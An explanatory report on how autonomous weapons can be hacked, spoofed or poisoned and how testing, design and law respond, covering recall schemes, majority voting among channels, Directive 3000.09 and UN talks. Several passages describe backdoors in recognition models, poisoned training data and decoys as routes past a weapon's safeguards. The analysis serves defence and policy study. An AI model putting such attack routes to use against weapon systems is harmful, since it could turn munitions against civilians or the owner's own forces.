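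Klincewicz illustrates the problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Engineers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. People ignore such irrelevant facts without effort. Klincewicz expects any program that can do the same to be enormously complex and therefore full of bugs, some of which hackers could exploit. He concludes that outsiders would be more likely to hijack weapons running such programs than any other military system.

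This conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because a flaw is useful only to an attacker who can reach it. If a weapon has B flaws and an attacker can reach a share r of them, the number that matters is

E = B × r

Suppose a remotely controlled drone has 200 flaws, and an attacker can reach 10 per cent of them, or 20, by radio. An autonomous version has 2,000 flaws but no command link. If an attacker can reach 0.5 per cent of them through its sensors, that is 10 flaws. If the share is 2 per cent, it is 40. Autonomy could therefore halve or double the number of flaws an attacker can reach, and Klincewicz gives no figures to show which is more likely.

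His examples, the Predator videos and the RQ-170, also give the argument little support, because neither is a confirmed hijacking. In a footnote he admits that he assumes, without measuring it, that hacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the rules. The argument also applies mainly to ambitious weapons, since a munition that only homes in on radar transmitters doesn't need software that weighs consequences.

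But a count of bugs leaves out any backdoor planted in a recognition model, so it may understate the danger in newer weapons.

### Fewer people to notice

Vignard raises a harder problem, which is that the further operators are from a weapon in space and time, the longer a flaw or an intrusion may go unnoticed. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it. A weapon that loiters out of contact for a long time gives an enemy time to look for such flaws, while its owner may be unable to repair it, recall it or shut it down.

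Strange behaviour may not alert operators to a problem, because good decisions can also look strange. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human", but the move was good. Vignard points out that operators who get used to surprising decisions lose one of the signs that something has gone wrong.

The American Patriot air-defence system suggests how a nearby crew can limit the harm from a malfunction. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. These were accidents, not sabotage, and the people at the controls didn't prevent them. But the crews could stop when they saw that something was wrong. Scharre imagines the same system running with nobody able to halt it. It would probably have repeated the error that destroyed the first aircraft, which it mistook for a missile.

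One-way reporting would let a distant commander notice such an error, as long as the intruder hadn't falsified the reports, but the commander couldn't intervene.

### Recalling an isolated weapon

Nobody can recall a weapon that accepts no incoming messages. How much this matters depends mostly on how long the weapon stays active. CNAS argues against requiring a way to deactivate every weapon at every step. Its example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and commanders might switch to unguided bombs, which could do more damage to civilians.

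A loitering munition is a different matter. Scharre compares an American missile that homes in on radars and flies for about four and a half minutes with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours and may be impossible to recall. If an army launches λ such munitions an hour and each can fly for T hours, the number in the air is

N = λT

as long as none of them finds a target. With 20 launches an hour and a flight time of 2.5 hours, 50 munitions are in the air when a ceasefire begins, and the last could attack two and a half hours later. A timer that ends each flight after 30 minutes cuts the number to ten. It needs no link, so it fits Nyagudi's rules, but each munition then has only a fifth of the time to search.

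A weapon that can't receive an abort command must decide on board whether to abort, which it can do only if its sensors can detect the reason. A camera can't detect a ceasefire agreement, for example. If the operator loaded the wrong area, the weapon will check its position against that same area and miss the error.

A surrender is at least visible. According to Sparrow, tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and getting out onto or beside the vehicle, and a machine could plausibly learn to recognise this. Surrender by soldiers on foot is much harder to recognise, because the weapon would have to detect that they had dropped their rifles, left cover and raised their hands, and the signals vary between countries and types of unit.

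The weapon would also have to judge whether a surrender was sincere. Enemy troops could pretend to surrender whenever it approached and resume fighting once it had left. That is a war crime, but if the weapon can't send pictures, nobody may ever find out. The enemy could then easily keep the weapon from attacking if it was programmed to spare anyone who surrenders, as the law requires.

Sparrow considers giving troops beacons that transmit an internationally agreed surrender signal. He doubts that militias would have them, and soldiers who lost theirs could no longer surrender to a machine. Detecting the signal would also require putting a radio receiver back into an isolated weapon. Message authentication couldn't protect this receiver from abuse, because the enemy has to be able to send the signal.

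The United States abandoned one weapon partly over this problem. It developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition, after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. The munition could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. CNAS reports that LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search grew longer or wider. A data link could have let an operator step in, but it would have raised the price and created new vulnerabilities.

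### A receiver for one order

A middle option is to give the weapon a receiver that accepts only an order to abort. Before launch, the command centre picks a long random number r, keeps it secret, and loads only its hash, H(r), into the weapon. To recall the weapon, the command centre broadcasts r. The weapon hashes whatever it receives and aborts if the result matches H(r).

An enemy who dismantles a captured weapon finds only H(r). That isn't enough to forge the order, whereas a shared key would be. Anyone listening learns r when the centre broadcasts it, so each weapon or group of weapons needs its own r.

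The channel still brings back some of the risk that isolation removed. Someone who steals the list of numbers can call off an entire attack, though they can't choose a new target. The receiver's software might also contain a flaw that lets an attacker do more than abort. Keeping every message the same short length reduces this risk, because the software can then be very simple. The antenna gives microwaves another way in. Designers need to plan the abort procedure as carefully as the response to a lost control link. Disarming the warhead and steering towards empty ground is probably the safest choice, if any is within reach.

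Jamming is the hardest risk to remove. If the weapon carries on until it receives the recall code r, a jammer can block the recall. The enemy under attack has no reason to do this deliberately, but its jammers may be blocking every frequency to stop other drones. Alternatively, the weapon can abort unless it receives a fresh "continue" signal every few minutes. The owner can then stop it by not sending the signal, but any jammer can also stop it by blocking the signal, so the weapon loses the resistance to jamming that autonomy was supposed to give it.

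Designers can combine the "continue" signal with a timer. Jamming is usually weaker on the way to the search area, so a weapon could require the signal during the approach and switch to a short timer when it arrives. The timer limits how long the weapon is beyond recall, but also how long it can search. An enemy who can jam the approach route can still turn the weapon back.

### Where the attacker goes next

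Removing the link doesn't remove the enemy's reasons for attacking the weapon. Vignard lists false sensor inputs, altered training data and corrupted data streams among the ways to subvert an autonomous weapon, and none of them needs a command link. Other defences also leave the attacker with somewhere else to go:

| Defence | What it hinders | Where an attacker can turn |
|---|---|---|
| No command link | Jamming and false commands | Sensors, satellite navigation, the computer that loads the mission |
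| Software that selects targets without an operator | Bribing or misleading the operator | Training data, the people who label it, decoys |
| One-way reporting | Hijacking through the reporting link | The command centre's receivers |
| Fibre-optic control | Radio jamming | The cable and the crew |
| Navigation by camera | False satellite signals | Stored maps, the appearance of the ground |
| Signed updates | Updates from outsiders | The signing key and those who can use it |
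| Shielding | Microwaves | Openings for sensors, the ground station |
| Abort-only receiver | Attacks that the owner no longer wants | The recall numbers |

Forcing an attacker to switch methods is worthwhile if the new method is harder. Jamming requires a transmitter in the right place at the right time, and it affects only the weapons within range, for as long as it lasts. Poisoning training data requires access months or years in advance, and the attacker has to guess what will matter by the time of the war. But if it works, it can affect every weapon that uses the model, and no operator is there to overrule a wrong label.

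More autonomy therefore protects best against an enemy who has plenty of jammers but no access to factories, laboratories or staff. It may leave the owner worse off against a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare. Decoys are an exception, since even a poorly equipped enemy can build them.

The drawbacks of giving up the link also depend on the type of weapon. They are small for one that flies for minutes and recognises a single, distinctive kind of target. A weapon that searches a town for hours needs much more software, meets many more situations that its designers didn't foresee, and is much more likely to need recalling.

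### One flaw in 1,000 weapons

Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, and each fails independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The expected number of failures is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The chance that more than 20 fail is below 0.2 per cent, so the army can plan for the losses by keeping a few spares.

Now suppose that all 1,000 weapons share one flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of being triggered. If it is triggered, they all fail, and otherwise none do. The average is still ten failures, so a reliability figure that gives only the average would be the same for both fleets.

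Something like the second case has happened without an enemy causing it. According to Scharre, eight F-22 fighters lost all their computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. They had the same software and met the same condition, which nobody had tested.

A flaw shared by many weapons is more dangerous when there is an enemy who knows how to trigger it deliberately. Capturing one weapon may be enough to find the flaw, and the attacker can then save it for when it matters most in the war. Scharre's worst case is a large number of weapons attacking their own side at once. An attacker may not need to go that far, since Vignard expects that one successful subversion could ground a whole class of weapons while investigators looked for the cause.

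Scharre argues that human soldiers have some natural protection against widespread failure, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A false report that reaches all of them weakens this protection, but many would still question an order to fire on their own base. Weapons running identical software will all respond the same way.

An army can imitate this variety by buying different designs. If it has two designs, 500 weapons of each, and each design has its own flaw with a 1 per cent chance of being triggered, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls to

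0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The chance of losing at least half of it almost doubles, from 1 to 1.99 per cent. The average number of failures stays at ten. Diversity doesn't make failures rarer, but it makes a total failure much less likely.

This benefit shrinks quickly if the designs share a part. Suppose a tenth of each design's risk comes from a component they have in common, such as a recognition model or a piece of message-handling software. The chance of losing both is then

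0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

about 11 times higher than with no shared part.

Diversity also makes weapons harder to use together. Different designs have to exchange data and recognise one another as friendly, which is easiest if they follow the same standards. Vignard warns that systems from different suppliers may interact in unforeseen ways and even cause friendly fire, and that testing them together is difficult, slow and expensive. The number of pairs to test rises from one with two designs to 45 with ten. Each design also needs its own spare parts, training and software fixes.

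A reasonable compromise is to standardise the message format but have separate teams write the programs that read it, and to train separate recognition models on separately collected data. A weakness in the format would still affect every design, and separate teams often make mistakes at the same difficult points. This approach also costs nearly twice as much as doing the work once. For most armies, two independent designs would probably be better value than ten that share a chip, a model or a software library.

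## How is resistance tested, and what do the rules require?

Testers have to attack a weapon to find out whether its defences work, because design documents can't show this. They have to attack it again when its software changes. The stages of testing are easiest to follow with an example, the hypothetical loitering munition that uses a thermal camera to search for armoured vehicles.

### From threat model to retest

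Testers begin with a threat model, a written list of who might attack the munition, what they want, what access they have and how long they can prepare. It might include a jamming crew, soldiers who build decoys, an engineer with a captured munition, and an intelligence service that has bribed someone at the camera supplier. Testers use the list to plan their tests, and reviewers can use it to see which attacks won't be tested. If it leaves out the planning computer, the munition can pass every later test while that computer remains vulnerable.

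Component tests come next because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Testers send false satellite signals to the receiver in a shielded room, feed the radio software millions of malformed messages (a method called fuzzing) and run a backdoor scanner on the recognition model. They get figures for one part under known conditions, such as the jamming strength at which the receiver loses its position, but learn little about how the parts affect one another. The altimeter on the White Sands helicopter would have passed a component test, but false GPS signals could still force the aircraft down.

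Engineers can find that sort of fault on a test bench by connecting the munition's real computers to a simulator that supplies the sensor readings, then running thousands of missions with different false inputs. The evidence is only as reliable as the simulator, and simulated heat, dust and radio reflections are often too regular.

An independent team then attacks the whole system, including the ground station, the update server and the crew. Outsiders are worth paying for because designers tend to test the attacks they have already defended against. If the team gets in, the army has found a route it can close. If the team fails, the army knows only that this team could not get in with the time and access it had. The team may have had three weeks, whereas a foreign intelligence service may have years.

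Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws are left. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with ten in common, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

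In field trials, the munition flies over real ground against people who freely jam it, move vehicles and set out decoys. These trials give the best evidence about the whole weapon, but only a limited amount. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the munition fails on fewer than 1 per cent of missions, the army needs 299 flights without a failure, by the same calculation as for inspecting a sample of cameras. Even then, the result holds only for the conditions on the range. JDAM bombs began missing within weeks of reaching Ukraine, under jamming that earlier trials had evidently not prepared them for.

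A software change puts much of this evidence in doubt, because the 299 flights tested the old version. Armies won't repeat them all for every monthly update, but they can rerun the automated tests on the bench, compare the results with the previous version's and fly a few missions. That is reasonable for ordinary code, where engineers can often trace which functions use the changed lines. But retraining a recognition model may change all its weights, so an update that helps it recognize targets despite one disguise may make it worse at something nobody thought to recheck.

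### What auditors found in American weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of such tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. When testers rebooted one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for it.

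In its annual report for fiscal 2014, the Pentagon's own test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, had already reported significant vulnerabilities in nearly every programme it had tested for cybersecurity, including outdated and badly configured software.

Development tests are meant to find flaws, so "nearly all" is less damning than it sounds. The response to the flaws was more damning. Programme officials told the GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic, and in one case staff had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. The GAO also thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because some programmes had never been tested and the tests didn't cover the full range of threats. It didn't name the weapons, and its findings cover weapons in general, so they show little about how autonomous ones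 compare.

In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO reviewed the contracts of five weapon programmes and found that three had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Manufacturers have little reason to build in protections that the contract doesn't require, and testers then have no agreed standard to hold them to. All these findings are years old, so they show which mistakes the Pentagon made but not how secure its current weapons are.

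The test office has had fewer people to test weapons since May 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

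The committee's text would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help reveal sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug. A single munition diving into an empty field would look like an accident, but 40 similar reports from units with the same camera would be a reason to take cameras apart. The repository would need good protection, since an enemy could use it to learn how American weapons fail.

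### Voting among three channels

Tests will always miss something, so designers also try to build weapons that can tolerate a compromised part. One method is to have three channels do the same job and have the weapon act on the majority result. Each channel is a complete system that can produce a result by itself, such as a camera with its own computer and recognition model.

Suppose an enemy has a probability p of compromising each channel, and the channels are independent. The vote fails if the enemy compromises at least two of the three:

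P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 10 per cent, this is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

The third channel also helps against an enemy who wants to stop an attack, because corrupting one channel is no longer enough, as it would be if there were only two and both had to agree. The table compares the arrangements, first against an enemy who wants the weapon to strike the wrong object and then against one who wants it to hold its fire.

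| Arrangement | Enemy causes a wrongful strike | Enemy blocks a rightful strike |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 10% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

An army that cares most about wrongful strikes might still prefer two channels that must agree, which are also lighter and cheaper than three.

When the vote is on a position, three instruments never give exactly the same number, so the computer can take the middle value. If inertial navigation puts the weapon 1,200 metres along its route, image matching 1,210 and a satellite receiver fed false signals 2,100, the middle value is 1,210 and the false one has almost no effect. This fails if satellite positions have been correcting the inertial system, because the false signals can then move two of the three values.

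Such shared weaknesses use up the benefit quickly. Suppose a fifth of each channel's 10 per cent risk comes from something all three have in common, such as a software library. That leaves an 8 per cent separate risk for each channel and a 2 per cent chance of losing all three together. With separate risks of 8 per cent, the vote fails 1.8 per cent of the time, so the total is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.018 ≈ 0.038

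or about 3.8 per cent. More than half of that comes from the shared part. The component that counts the votes is itself shared. If the three channels are fully independent but the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of compromising the vote counter, the total is again about 3.8 per cent. Designers therefore keep it as simple as they can.

Removing every shared component still doesn't make the channels independent against a deliberate attacker. Imagine that four out of five adversaries can't compromise any channel, while the fifth can compromise each one half the time. Averaged over all five, the risk per channel is still 10 per cent. Against the capable adversary the vote fails half the time, since 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5. The overall failure rate is therefore

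0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

or 10 per cent, no better than a single channel. The three channels have nothing in common in this example except the enemy they face. A real attacker can do better still by picking the two weakest channels, learning from the first how to break the second, and waiting until both attacks are ready. Worn-out parts don't plan like this, so the textbook formula suits breakdowns much better than it suits sabotage.

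Even accidental mistakes in separately written programs are less independent than designers would like. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, because the programmers had made mistakes at the same difficult points.

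Pentagon software policy may add to the overlap. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that directs the department to use existing software before writing anything new and to share custom code across the department. Some sensitive systems are exempt. Reuse saves money, and the most obvious bugs in well-used code have often been fixed already. But if three channels reuse the same library, they again share the risk of a flaw in it.

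The instruction is stricter about AI-generated code. Developers must treat it as unverified, put it through much the same security testing as code written by people, and have a person approve changes to functions critical for safety or security. They must also record which models and significant datasets they used. Like a bill of materials, these records would help the department find the affected software if a coding model is found to repeatedly insert the same flaw.

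### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense directive that defines autonomous weapons also contains the most detailed public rules on testing them. It requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testing it against passive targets wouldn't be enough.

The security duties cover most of the layers. Designers must include cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to what could happen if the weapon struck the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. The relevant staff must be able to audit data sources. Any AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Programmes must analyse unexpected behaviour and repeatedly test whether the weapon would survive cyber-attacks. These duties apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes.

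Changes made after the first round of operational testing need testing to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, testers have to study its behaviour in that state. A change to how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. Someone must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings or incoming data that would make earlier test results unreliable.

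Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the forces receive them. A weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures. Changes in countermeasures could often require new reviews in a war like the one in Ukraine, where jammers change within months, but only if someone judges those changes to be substantial.

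Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous munitions and guns that defend a base against incoming drones under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing duties still apply.

The directive doesn't apply to mines or unarmed vehicles. It wouldn't cover a modern CAPTOR, even though the mine chooses its own targets. It also wouldn't cover an American equivalent of the K3 Scout patrol boat, even if the boat carried the same camera as an armed drone.

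The rules leave much to judgement. Their key words are "appropriate", "sufficient" and "rigorous", and they don't specify a number of test flights or an acceptable failure rate. They put a senior official in charge of developing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but don't contain any. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a weapon had passed, given the same test results. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns.

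Before a weapon enters service, testers must show that the department can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This should help an army keep up with an enemy who changes disguises, but it also means that every such weapon has a fast route for new software, which an attacker with the signing key could use too.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security was still discussing the update as pending. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text, so it isn't clear what has changed, if anything. The department could have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it.

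CSIS points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews should stop the rules from falling a decade behind the technology. But they may be awkward for the designers of a weapon that takes six years to develop, who could face six versions of the rules.

The memorandum's aims are in tension. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists faster adoption of AI alongside assurance that systems in service are robust, steerable and controllable. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies, the government must also use contracts or other methods to make sure that nobody, whether a vendor or an adversary, can switch off, weaken or alter a system in service unless the government knows about it and agrees.

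A contract can do this for vendors, because a supplier who secretly changed a weapon would be in breach. That would address the fear behind the F-35 dispute, at least for American buyers. A contract can't bind an adversary, though, and no test can guarantee that a dormant hardware Trojan is absent. The demand is better understood as a goal that justifies signed updates, logs and inspections than as something a programme can prove it has met.

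Other orders from the same year emphasized speed. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to get counter-drone systems to troops sooner, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and officials can grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

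There is a good case for this, because troops without a counter-drone weapon are also in danger and a second review that repeats the first adds no information. But the approach depends on officials recognising a material change. An enemy's new jammer changes the risk without changing the weapon, so an official who looks only at the weapon may conclude that the risk is the same. The memorandum also requires approving officials to use other services' test results, so a flaw that one service overlooks can spread to all of them.

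The independence of testing could suffer as well. On 30 September Hegseth began Project Agincourt, which is meant to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names one joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. People responsible for deploying a weapon have a reason to want it to pass its tests. They also know how troops will use it, so it makes sense for them to help design the trials while somebody else judges the results.

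Congress could make some of these duties harder to change by writing them into law. The department can rewrite a directive that binds its staff, but only Congress could change a statute that binds the department. In June 2026 U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee, and it has no legal force while it is there.

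### What the United Nations process has produced

International rules require much less. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed 11 guiding principles from a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The sixth is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists might get the weapons.

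The principle shows that governments accepted the danger as real, but it requires very little. A state could consider the danger of spoofing, decide that protection costs too much, and still comply. The principles are also a political commitment rather than a treaty. Another principle calls for risk assessment and mitigation throughout design, development, testing and deployment, but sets no standard for either.

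The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries instead gave the government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. The result could still be either a binding protocol or a non-binding text.

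Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision to extend talks a significant achievement, though the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week.

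The result is partly due to procedure, because the convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. No country has a veto there, but such a resolution can't oblige any state to sign a treaty. The states that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty among themselves, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might stay out.

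A future treaty might not cover security in much detail. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A weapon that is predictable in a laboratory can become unpredictable in combat if the enemy feeds it a false position. Whether a ban would cover such a weapon depends on whether negotiators count enemy interference as part of its normal operating conditions.

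### Must a state secure its weapons under existing law?

No treaty on the laws of war explicitly requires states to protect their weapons against hacking, so a lawyer who wants to establish such a duty has to derive it from more general rules.

The most promising rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The same protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective. The argument is that if an enemy can easily turn a munition towards a village, its owner can't reliably direct it, so the state has to examine how well the munition resists interference.

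The standard objection is that Article 36 concerns a weapon's normal or expected use. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, a state doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A hijacker's use of a munition could count as such misuse.

This objection is weaker for jamming, spoofing and decoys. They are ordinary conditions of war, and a reviewer who ignored them would be assessing a use that nobody expects, so the case for a duty to test against them is fairly good. The case is weaker for hijacking with a stolen key, which is rarer and fits the idea of misuse better because it puts the weapon under another party's command.

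When a weapon is used, Article 57 of the protocol also requires those who plan the attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that limit civilian harm. A commander who knows that satellite signals near a town are false shouldn't send a munition there that depends on them. The rule covers dangers that the commander knows about or could feasibly discover, but it doesn't directly address a flaw that has been hidden since the weapon was made.

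States also have different obligations. The United States, Israel and Turkey, among others, have not joined the protocol. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, still requires them to distinguish civilians from military targets, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether it also requires Article 36 reviews. The United States reviews its weapons because its own policy requires it, so it can argue that reviews are good practice without accepting that other states could hold it to them.

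If an intruder uses a weapon to kill civilians, the intruder's side is the obvious one to blame. The owner might share responsibility for leaving the weapon poorly protected, but there is no settled rule for how much protection is enough. If owners were liable only for flaws they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. A rule requiring an independent test attack before deployment and after major changes would remove the excuse of not knowing.
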